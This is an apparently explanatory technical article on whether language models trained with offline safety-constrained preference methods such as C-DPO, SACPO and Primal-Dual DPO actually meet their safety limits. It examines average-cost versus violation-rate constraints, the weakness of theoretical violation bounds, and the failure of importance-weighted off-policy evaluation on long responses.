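# Checking whether language models trained offline on preference data meet their safety constraints

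## What the constraint requires and why offline training does not check it

Safety-constrained preference training methods fine-tune a language model so that people find its responses as helpful as possible while the harm in those responses stays below a limit. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and have people mark which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network learns from these judgments to score responses. The language model then writes new responses, and training adjusts it to produce ones that score higher. Since 2023, offline preference training has become a popular alternative that needs less compute. It uses a fixed set of compared responses and does no reinforcement learning on the model's own new responses.

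The constraint applies to the responses that the finished model will write, but the training loss is computed on stored responses. A low loss is not evidence that the model meets the constraint, so researchers have to check that separately. How hard this is depends on what the constraint requires, which is often less than the word suggests.

### The constrained problem

A *policy* $\pi$ is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on example conversations, and limits how far the new policy can move from it.

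A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The theory assumes that annotators' choices reflect two functions that nobody observes directly, a reward $r(x,y)$, which is higher for more helpful responses, and a cost $c(x,y)$, which is higher for more harmful ones. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Under this model, an annotator prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A *cost model* is a network trained on human harmlessness labels to estimate $c$.

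*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adds the assumption that a reviewer calls a response unsafe with probability $\sigma(c(x,y))$, which gives the cost a meaning. Half of all reviewers would call a response with a cost of 0 unsafe, compared with about 88% for a cost of 2 and about 12% for a cost of −2.

Most of this literature takes its problem from Safe RLHF, a reinforcement-learning method by Josef Dai and colleagues. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, carried it over to training without reinforcement learning, in a method they call C-DPO. The problem reads:

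$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)]\le C_{\text{limit}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts from a distribution $D$ and the policy's own responses to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The left side of the constraint is the policy's *expected cost*, and $C_{\text{limit}}$ is the *cost limit*, often zero. Offline training does not check the constraint because the average is over the new policy's responses, as the subscript $y\sim\pi$ indicates, and those do not exist until someone trains the policy and samples from it.

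Other papers write the constraint a little differently. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses a safety score that must average at least $b$, which is the same constraint with the sign reversed. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the new policy to beat the reference policy's average safety score by a margin. The two forms are equivalent if the reference policy's average is known, but the margin has a practical advantage because it depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, which are all that comparisons can determine. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to the cost of both responses leaves every comparison unchanged. An absolute limit therefore needs information that comparisons don't provide about where zero lies, such as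 labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe.

A policy can satisfy the margin form of the constraint and still be quite harmful. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the model had an average cost of 10.63 before preference training. Lowering that by 5 would leave an average of 5.63, still well above zero.

### An average is not a rate, and neither is a prohibition

"The model satisfies its safety constraint" could mean any of these:

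- **Average cost below a limit:** $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le C_{\text{limit}}$.
- **Violation rate below a limit:** the share of responses that are unsafe is at most, say, 1%.
- **No unsafe response at all:** $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt in the distribution and every response the policy could give.

If the cost limit is zero, a policy that never gives an unsafe response also meets the other two requirements. Otherwise, a policy can have an acceptable average cost but a high violation rate, or the reverse. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 40. The average is −0.5, which is within the limit of zero, even though one response in ten is very harmful. Or suppose 99% have a cost of −0.1 and 1% have a cost of 20. The violation rate is only 1%, but the average is about +0.1, so the policy fails the limit on average cost. Very safe responses can offset very harmful ones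 in the average but not in the violation rate.

A real model can meet a limit on average cost while many of its responses exceed it. Liu and colleagues had their preferred C-DPO model answer 2,000 test prompts five times each and scored the responses with a public cost model. The average cost was −0.58, which meets their limit of zero, with a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the responses would be above zero. The 49% is only an illustration, since the real distribution may have a different shape, but with a spread that large, no plausible shape would make nearly all the responses safe. When one sample prompt asked for the steps to smuggle illegal goods across a border, this model supplied them. A more cautious version, with an average cost of −9.47, answered the same prompt by discussing licences and customs clearance.

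Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model they chose produces more harmful responses than the cautious one. They chose it because it earns a higher reward (4.26 against 2.90) and its average cost is still within the limit. This is the right choice for the problem as stated. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, allowing a higher average cost makes a higher reward possible, so a good solution will tend to be close to the limit.

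Why settle for the average, then? Du and colleagues start from the strict version and relax it, on the ground that it is hard to solve with neural networks: the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero. The form of the solution makes the difficulty plain. If training subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

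where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A high cost shrinks a response's probability, and no finite $\lambda$ shrinks it to zero. If the reference policy could produce a harmful response, so can the new one. An expected cost, by contrast, is a single number that varies smoothly with the policy, and anyone can estimate it by sampling. The relaxation makes the problem tractable, at the cost of a much weaker promise.

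### What the DPO loss contains

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the basis of nearly all the offline methods here. It raises the probability of the preferred stored response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. The derivation starts from the formula above with $\lambda=0$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

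$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the reference policy could write, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly over a dataset of $N$ stored pairs:

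$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each pair contributes four probabilities to the DPO loss, one for each response under each policy. Only $Z(x)$ involved any other responses, and it cancels. As a result, DPO takes little compute, but its loss has no term for what the policy does outside the stored pairs.

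A small example shows how much that leaves open. Take one prompt and one stored pair, a safe response A that annotators preferred and an unsafe response B that they rejected. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, so its two terms cancel. Now compare two policies that training might produce:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (stored, safe) | 0.18 | 0.018 |
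| Probability of B (stored, unsafe) | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Probability of all other safe responses | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Probability of all other unsafe responses | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Ratio of A to B | 9 | 9 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Violation rate | 6% | 30.2% |

The loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, which is 9 in both columns, so the two policies have the same loss for every value of $\beta$. That loss is lower than the reference policy's, which is 0.693. But Policy 2 gives an unsafe response five times as often as Policy 1. Suppose each safe response has a cost of −1 and each unsafe one has a cost of 3. Policy 1 then has an expected cost of −0.76 and Policy 2 an expected cost of about +0.21. With a limit of zero, only Policy 1 satisfies the constraint, even though the losses are equal.

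In the constrained problem, the divergence penalty could rule out Policy 2. If the reference policy rarely writes unsafe responses of the other kinds, Policy 2 has moved far from it and would be penalized for it. But the DPO loss never computes the divergence. The penalty remains only as the factor $\beta$ in front of the two log-ratios, which involve only A and B.

Real training uses thousands of pairs and one shared set of weights, so a model that learns to decline one stored request will often decline similar ones. This is presumably why these methods work as well as they do. The example shows only that one cannot tell from the loss which of the two policies a model has learned, not that training tends towards Policy 2.

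The same is true of the safety-constrained versions of the loss. C-DPO computes $r-\lambda c$ for both responses in each stored pair, marks the response with the higher value as preferred, and runs ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs. SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, first trains on helpfulness pairs, then runs DPO again on harmlessness pairs, with the helpfulness-trained model as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

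SafeDPO, by Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues, uses stored safe/unsafe labels. According to two later papers on safety training, *BSO* (2026) and *Suan* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two responses in any pair where the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. In all three methods, the loss is computed only on stored responses.

### Where training does sample new responses

Although the loss does not measure cost, offline methods may measure it when setting the *multiplier* $\lambda$, the weight of cost against reward. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too large, the policy gives up helpfulness unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues derive a rule that raises $\lambda$ when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This rule requires the average cost of the policy's own responses or a substitute for it, and the methods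 differ in what they use.

| Method | Source | Responses sampled to set λ | Who or what scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Liu and colleagues | the current policy's, between rounds | a public cost model |
| SACPO | Wachi and colleagues | none during training | nobody |
| Primal-Dual DPO, as analysed | Du and colleagues | the current policy's, every round | human reviewers |
| Primal-Dual DPO, fixed λ | Du and colleagues | none during training | nobody |
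| Primal-Dual DPO, adaptive λ | Du and colleagues | the current policy's | a public cost model |
| MoCAN | Huang and colleagues | the reference policy's, before training | public reward and cost models |
| PeCAN | Huang and colleagues | the reference policy's, before training | no separate scorer; the log-probabilities of models that DPO has already trained |

C-DPO comes closest to a direct check. After each round of DPO, Liu and colleagues draw 1,000 random prompts from the training set, sample four responses to each from the current policy, and average the cost model's 4,000 scores. They sample because using every prompt and many more responses would take too much computation. In their run, $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4, and they kept the highest-reward model whose measured cost met the limit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits C-DPO with "explicit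 safety guarantees". That seems overstated, because the procedure provides only an average over training prompts, as scored by one learned model.

Wachi and colleagues avoid evaluating the model during training because, they argue, evaluations are noisy and repeatedly retraining in response to them is slow and unstable. Instead, they train separate models at several values of $\beta/\lambda$ and compare them afterwards. P-SACPO, a variant that needs less compute, averages the weights of a model trained for helpfulness and a very cautious one in different proportions.

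The comparison afterwards uses GPT-4 as a *model judge*, a language model that stands in for a human reviewer. GPT-4 judges whether the new model or the starting model answered more safely on 83 *red-team prompts*, which people wrote to provoke unsafe responses. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. It is useful for choosing among models, but it can't be compared with the threshold $b$ in the problem SACPO is designed to solve, because it is not an average cost.

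For any given $\lambda$, Primal-Dual DPO's loss is the same function of the same stored pairs as SACPO's. It looks more complicated, but the reference policy cancels out of it. Apart from the starting weights and some restrictions that the theory adds, the two methods differ in how they arrive at $\lambda$.

The version that Du and colleagues analyse has a proper measurement step. In each round the current policy answers a sample of prompts, and human reviewers label each response safe or unsafe several times over. The inverse of $\sigma$ then converts the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost: if three of ten labels say unsafe, the estimate is $\log(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$. The average of these estimates over all the sampled responses moves $\lambda$ up or down. (Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite cost whenever the labels for a response are unanimous, so anyone who used it would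 have to cap it.)

However, Du and colleagues did not use this step to train the models they tested, because collecting human feedback during training is expensive. One implementation fixes $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and takes no measurements during training. The other starts from the model with $\lambda=2$ and adjusts $\lambda$ over 20 further training steps, using a public cost model instead of human reviewers.

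Huang and colleagues take a different approach, in which $\lambda$ is settled before the new policy exists. They show that the best $\lambda$ minimises a function that involves only the reference policy's responses:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ is a response's safety score minus both the reference policy's average and the required margin. The exponential gives more weight to reference responses that score well, roughly as if the new policy were writing them. For MoCAN, the version that relies on scoring models, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 128,000 with public reward and cost models. That is far more than C-DPO samples in a round, and they can reuse the scores for any margin. But all the responses come from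 the reference policy, so the calculation predicts the new policy's safety rather than measuring it.

PeCAN does without the scoring models too. It first uses DPO to train one model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels. It then samples responses from the reference policy and records each one's probability under all three models. The safety score is the ratio of the harmlessness-trained model's probability to the reference policy's. Human judgment enters only through the stored labels, since no person or cost model scores the sampled responses.

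Huang and colleagues do not test whether PeCAN meets the constraint, because it has no safety model to test with. They report only win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo, on which PeCAN does slightly worse than MoCAN. They think this is mainly because the log-probabilities inaccurately measure what people find helpful and safe.

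## Proofs that bound the constraint violation

Several papers try to prove, before anyone samples from the finished policy, that it can't miss its safety limit by much. A *violation bound* is a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy misses the limit by no more than some amount. The probability is over the random collection of the preference data, not over individual responses. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one dataset in twenty would lead to a policy that misses by more.

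Unless the bound on the violation is zero, the policy may still violate the constraint. The bound can also be too large to be informative. If every safety score lies between −1 and 1 and the average must be at least 0, no policy can miss the constraint by more than 1, so a proof that it misses by less than 5 adds no information.

### SACPO's bound, term by term

Write $g^*$ for the true safety score, $\hat g$ for the estimate that the stored comparisons yield, and $b$ for the required average. Theorem 3 of Wachi and colleagues concerns the trained policy $\hat\pi$. If $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat g]\ge b$, then with high probability

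$$\big[\,b-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^*]\,\big]_+\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[U_g(x,y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\hat\Gamma(x,y)\Big)\right]$$

$$\hat\Gamma=\alpha\,(U_r+\lambda^*U_g)+|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda|\,B$$

The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true problem.

The "if" matters a great deal. Theorem 3 doesn't show that SACPO finds a policy that meets the estimated constraint. It starts from one that already does and limits how misleading the estimate can be. And that premise is awkward to check, because SACPO never trains a separate safety model. Its estimate is implicit in two policies, the final one and the helpfulness-trained one $\pi_r$:

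$$\hat g(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{\hat\lambda}\log\frac{\hat\pi(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}+\frac{\beta}{\hat\lambda}\log Y(x)$$

Like $Z(x)$ in ordinary DPO, $Y(x)$ cancels from the loss, but it doesn't cancel when someone wants to compare an average with $b$.

The quantity $U_g(x,y)$ measures how poorly the stored harmlessness comparisons cover a response, and $U_r$ does the same for helpfulness. Both depend on $d$ numbers, called *features*, that describe each prompt and response. If the two responses in each of $n$ stored pairs differ by one unit in a single feature, $U$ for that feature is about $1/\sqrt n$, so 100 pairs give 0.1 and 10,000 give 0.01. If the two responses in every pair have the same value of a feature, $U$ for that feature stays large no matter how many pairs there are.

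Multiplying the coverage term $U_g$ by $\alpha$ converts it to the units of the safety score, and the product $\alpha U_g$ is the most by which $\hat g$ can be wrong about a response. The factor $\alpha$ grows with $\sqrt d$ and roughly with $e^B$, where $B$ limits how extreme the scores can be. The exponential in $B$ arises because annotators nearly always agree when one response is far more harmful than the other, so it is hard to tell from their comparisons whether the difference is large or enormous.

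These proofs all assume linearity, meaning that the true reward and the true safety score are both weighted sums of features fixed in advance. Wachi and colleagues point out that reward models usually consist of a linear layer on top of a language model. But that describes how people build the estimate, and human judgments of harm needn't be linear in the network's features.

### How fast the exponential factor grows

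The remaining term, $\hat\Gamma$, is the sum of the error in the reward, the error in the safety score (weighted by the best multiplier $\lambda^*$) and the gap between $\lambda^*$ and the multiplier $\hat\lambda$ used in training. The theorem multiplies this sum by $2/\beta$ and exponentiates the result. Wachi and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$ when they trained for helpfulness first and $\beta=0.01$ when they trained for safety first.

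| Combined uncertainty | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 490 million |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Suppose the reward and safety estimates are each off by at most 0.05, $\lambda^*=1$, and the multiplier is exactly right. The combined uncertainty is 0.1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the violation is at most 0.05 × 7.4, or about 0.37. If each estimate can be off by as much as 0.25, the bound is about 5,500, which is useless for scores between −1 and 1.

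However, the factor comes from the last step of the proof, and the steps before it already give a usable bound:

$$b-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^*]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat g-g^*]\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_g]$$

In the two examples this gives 0.05 and 0.25. Wachi and colleagues then replace the average over the trained policy's responses with an average over those of $\pi^*$, weighting each response by $\hat\pi(y|x)/\pi^*(y|x)$. Each policy's probabilities are exponential in its score divided by $\beta$, so a small difference in scores can produce a huge ratio of probabilities. This last step makes it harder to check a finished model, because it replaces an average that anyone with the model can estimate by sampling from $\hat\pi$ with one that requires $\pi^*$, which nobody has.

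### The guarantee for Primal-Dual DPO

Du and colleagues prove a bound for the version of their method in which human reviewers label fresh responses in each of $K$ rounds. It has three parts. One shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ as the rounds continue. Another is the error in measuring the current policy's cost, which falls as reviewers label more responses and label each of them more often. The third comes from the stored data, and extra rounds or safety labels don't reduce it. For the harmlessness data it is proportional to

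$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_c]+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[U_c]\right)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy from round $k$ and $U_c$ measures coverage in the same way as $U_g$. The helpfulness data contribute a similar term. Du and colleagues conclude that the violation can come arbitrarily close to zero if coverage is good enough and there is enough of everything else.

A language model seems unlikely to have good enough coverage in this sense. Du and colleagues use one feature for every possible prompt–response pair. Any function is linear in such features, so assuming linearity doesn't restrict the model, but a label on one response gives no information about a near-copy with one word changed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 pieces to a single prompt. For a response that is in no stored pair, $\alpha U_c$ is at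 least the largest cost the theory allows. So for a policy that mostly writes new text, the bound is no more informative than the maximum cost already assumed.

The labelling term has a similar problem. It contains the square root of a fraction, the logarithm of the number of possible pairs over the number of labels per response. For 100-piece responses the logarithm is above 1,000, so reviewers would have to label each response more than a thousand times to bring the square root down to 1. This requirement probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real need for that many labels, but the guarantee depends on that proof.

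The theorem also applies only to a policy that the developer picks at random from the $K$ rounds, not to the last or the best-looking one. If nine policies have an expected cost of −1 and the tenth has +8, the random pick has an expected cost of −0.1 and satisfies a limit of zero, even though the tenth policy violates it. The proof assumes that training is restricted to policies whose implied rewards and costs stay within fixed ranges, but Du and colleagues say developers can omit this restriction in practice.

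Their online version adds an *exploration bonus* to the loss, a correction that is large for responses the data cover poorly and pushes the policy to give them more probability. Annotators then compare new responses, which adds the missing ones to the dataset. This replaces the coverage terms in the bound with one proportional to the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs divided by $K$. With $10^{450}$ possible responses, that isn't much of an improvement in practice, and the training is no longer offline.

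### Two criticisms of earlier proofs

Du and colleagues object that SACPO's bound contains the multiplier gap $|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda|$, which "can be unbounded" because SACPO has no procedure for learning $\lambda^*$. In SACPO's theorem the gap is at most $\Lambda$, because Wachi and colleagues prove that $\lambda^*$ can't exceed $\Lambda$ and assume that $\hat\lambda$ doesn't either. The objection is still partly right, because $\Lambda$ is a ratio that depends on how much reward the unknown best policy earns, and nothing in the algorithm keeps $\hat\lambda$ below it. Du and colleagues don't avoid this problem, since they assume they know an upper bound on the same ratio, and in practice they tune that bound by trial and error. Their analysed method does, however, have a rule that moves the multiplier in the right direction.

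The gap also matters less for safety than the objection implies. In Theorem 3 it only enlarges a factor that multiplies $U_g$, so with enough well-spread data the bound goes to zero even if the multiplier is wrong. The direct bound over the trained policy's own responses doesn't include the gap. Once a policy meets the estimated constraint, a wrong multiplier mainly reduces helpfulness.

Du and colleagues also criticize the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, which fixes $\lambda$ before training. They argue that the method's guarantee requires the best policy for the true problem to also satisfy the constraint when the learned safety model scores its responses, and that this is hard to verify. I agree, because nobody has the best policy. I also expect the requirement to fail often. When the constraint limits helpfulness, the best policy meets it with no margin, so a safety model that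 scores that policy's responses even slightly too harshly will rule it out.

That error would make the trained policy less helpful. The opposite error, a safety model that scores too leniently, leads to violations.

### Bounds without the exponential factor

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove a bound without the exponential factor or the assumption about the best policy. Training maximizes the reward implied by one group of annotators' comparisons, while the average reward for a second group must stay above a minimum. The mathematics is the same if the second group's labels are about safety.

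Their bound stays with the trained policy's own responses. If $\varepsilon$ is the most by which the estimated score can be wrong, then

$$\text{violation}\;\le\;\big[\,\varepsilon-(\text{estimated average}-\text{required average})\,\big]_+$$

If the estimate is 0.3 above the requirement and can be off by at most 0.2, there is no violation. If it is only 0.1 above, the violation is at most 0.1. The limit on the error holds for every multiplier at once, so a developer can try many and choose one afterwards.

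The same reasoning leads to a stricter algorithm, which raises the requirement by $\varepsilon$ before training. Any policy it returns meets the original constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$. If even a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response can't meet the raised requirement, the algorithm stops and reports that it could not certify a policy. The original problem may still have a solution in that case, but the data are too weak to show it.

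*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes MOPO, which uses a similar precaution. MOPO maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. It applies those minimums to a lower-bound estimate of each objective, because errors in estimating from offline data can make a policy violate a naively applied constraint. Training adds to the danger from random error, because a procedure that searches for the most helpful policy the estimate allows will tend to find one whose safety is overestimated.

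Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their theoretical claim is that it achieves *Pareto optimality*, meaning that no objective can improve without another getting worse. A Pareto-optimal policy can still violate a safety limit, since it can be both very helpful and very harmful.

### Putting numbers into a bound

None of these papers reports a numerical violation bound for a language model that writes its own responses. Latham and Moharrami come closest, with a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They maximized safety subject to a constraint on helpfulness. Their policy only chooses between the two stored responses to each prompt. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on about 7,000 test examples.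 These figures come from learned scores, and Latham and Moharrami warn that they don't prove the true constraint holds.

They don't report $\varepsilon$ for this test, but they give nearly everything needed to calculate it: 768 features, about 74,000 pairs, and fitted weights with a norm of about 116. Their formula contains the factor $e^{2B}$, which is about $10^{100}$ when $B=116$, so the formula returns its cap of $2B$, or 232. This means the estimated scores could be wrong by 232, while the whole shortfall was 0.24.

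A smaller $B$ helps, but not enough. Suppose $B=1$, the formula's unspecified constant is 1, $\delta=0.05$ and the pairs cover all 768 features as evenly as possible. With 74,000 pairs, $\varepsilon$ is then about 13 before the cap, for scores between −1 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.3 billion pairs. Latham and Moharrami also give a sharper bound that uses only the average features of the policy's responses. This bound could be much smaller if the data cover that average well.

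To compute even the sharper version for a real model, a user would need to know:

- features in which the true safety score is linear, or a limit on how far it departs from linearity;
- a limit $B$ on the weights behind the true score, which the fitted weights don't supply;
- the numerical constant that the proofs leave unspecified;
- where zero lies on the safety scale;
- the prompts the model will meet, and the average features of its responses to them.

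SACPO's version would also require $\lambda^*$ and responses from $\pi^*$. More preference data won't settle whether the linearity assumption holds, because the error from a wrong set of features may not shrink as the dataset grows. The last item on the list requires sampling from the finished model. A developer with those samples can have people label them and test the constraint statistically, without assuming anything about features.

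## Estimates from stored data and the problem of drift

Labelling a new model's responses takes time and money, and a developer has to do it again after every training run. Reusing the stored responses, which already have labels, would be much cheaper. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to do this by estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. It can work when the policies choose among a few options, but it mostly fails for long text.

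### Importance weighting

Suppose a policy $\pi_0$ wrote the stored responses and people have given each one a cost. The plain average of those costs describes $\pi_0$. To describe the new policy $\pi$ instead, one can count a response more heavily if $\pi$ is more likely to write it than $\pi_0$ was, and less heavily if $\pi$ is less likely to. This is *importance weighting*, and the algebra takes one line:

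$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\,c(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[w(x,y)\,c(x,y)]$$

Each stored response has a weight $w=\pi/\pi_0$, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy gives a safe answer 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, while the new policy gives them 99% and 1% of the time. The weights are then 1.1 and 0.1. If a safe answer has a cost of −1 and an unsafe one a cost of 3, then 100 stored responses, 90 safe and 10 unsafe, give an estimate of (90 × 1.1 × −1 + 10 × 0.1 × 3)/100 = −0.96, which is exactly the new policy's expected cost.

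The estimate is unbiased as long as $\pi_0$ could have produced everything that $\pi$ can. Language models usually meet this condition because they give nearly every text some tiny probability. The problem is the estimate's variance. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that it grows with the weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

A model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a variance of 0.04, a modest change in which the new policy typically makes a token about 20% more or less likely. If the ratios vary independently, the log of the whole weight has a variance of 8 after 200 tokens.

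The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, for which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of responses when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. If the log weights are roughly normal with variance $s^2$, the average of $w$ is 1 and the average of $w^2$ is $e^{s^2}$, so the effective share of the sample is $e^{-s^2}$.

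| Tokens per response | Variance of the log weight | Effective share | What 10,000 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 14% | 1,350 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.034% | 3 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.00001% | less than 1 |

In the 200-token case, the median weight is 0.018 and about 23 of the 10,000 responses account for half of the total weight, even though the KL divergence between the two policies is only 4. The policies that training has changed most, such as those trained with a small $\beta$, are the hardest to evaluate this way.

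An effective sample size computed from real weights can also be misleadingly high. In this example, a sample of 10,000 would usually give a value in the tens, because the enormous weights that bring the true value down to 3 are too rare to appear in the sample.

### Trials on language models

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried importance weighting on responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They wanted to estimate the quality of other policies' responses, and treated GPT-5's scores as the true quality. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the effective sample size was 0.7% of the stored responses, or about 35. It was 0.6% for Llama 3.3 70B with a different system prompt and 0.4% for a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers.

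Landesberg and Narayan also included the original model with only the seed changed. Its weights should all have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual sample size. They suspect mismatches in how the text was split into tokens, or variation in the probabilities returned by the model's interface. Real weights therefore contain measurement error as well as the variance shown in the worked example.

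The same collapse occurs with sequences of decisions. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used 500 logged cases to evaluate language models that recommend treatment. They capped the ratio at each step, which affected 89% of the ratios. For the base model, the effective sample was still 2.1 cases, and a single case carried 63% of the total weight.

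*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports moderate weights, with at most 0.29% of them reaching a cap of 50. An action in that study was a choice of tool and style for the next turn, so the weights didn't require a long product of ratios. But this kind of estimate can't detect harm in the wording of the response.

### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

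The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. In the 200-token example, a cap of 50 raises the effective sample from about 3 to about 300, but it also removes 38% of the total weight. If unsafe responses are equally common at every weight, a true violation rate of 10% is estimated at about 6%.

For a violation rate, this bias always goes in the dangerous direction. A clipped weight is never larger than the true one, so on average the estimate can only be too low. It is lowest when the new policy has become much more likely to write unsafe responses, because those are the responses with the largest weights. (Dividing by the sum of the weights, as many people do, removes this guarantee about the direction without removing the bias.)

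A *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights with an automatic scorer $\hat c$, such as a cost model. It scores $N$ unlabelled responses $\tilde y_j$ from the new policy, then uses the $n$ labelled stored responses to correct the scorer:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat c(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(c_i-\hat c(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The name comes from a large-sample result that the estimate is right if either the weights or the scorer is right. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold in the limit, and that with finite data both bias and variance depend heavily on which policy produced the log. In the 200-token example, most corrections are multiplied by weights close to zero, so the estimate is usually close to the scorer's average, though occasionally one huge weight shifts it substantially.

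Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) proved a version of this in *OTROPE* and tested several estimators on human preference data. They estimated how often people prefer a target model's responses to those of other models, given labels on responses from different models. They had no token probabilities, so they used a classifier to approximate the weights. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weighted combination of small language models as the scorer.

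| Method | Error for GPT-4 | Error for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Same correction without weights | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.153 | 0.228 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

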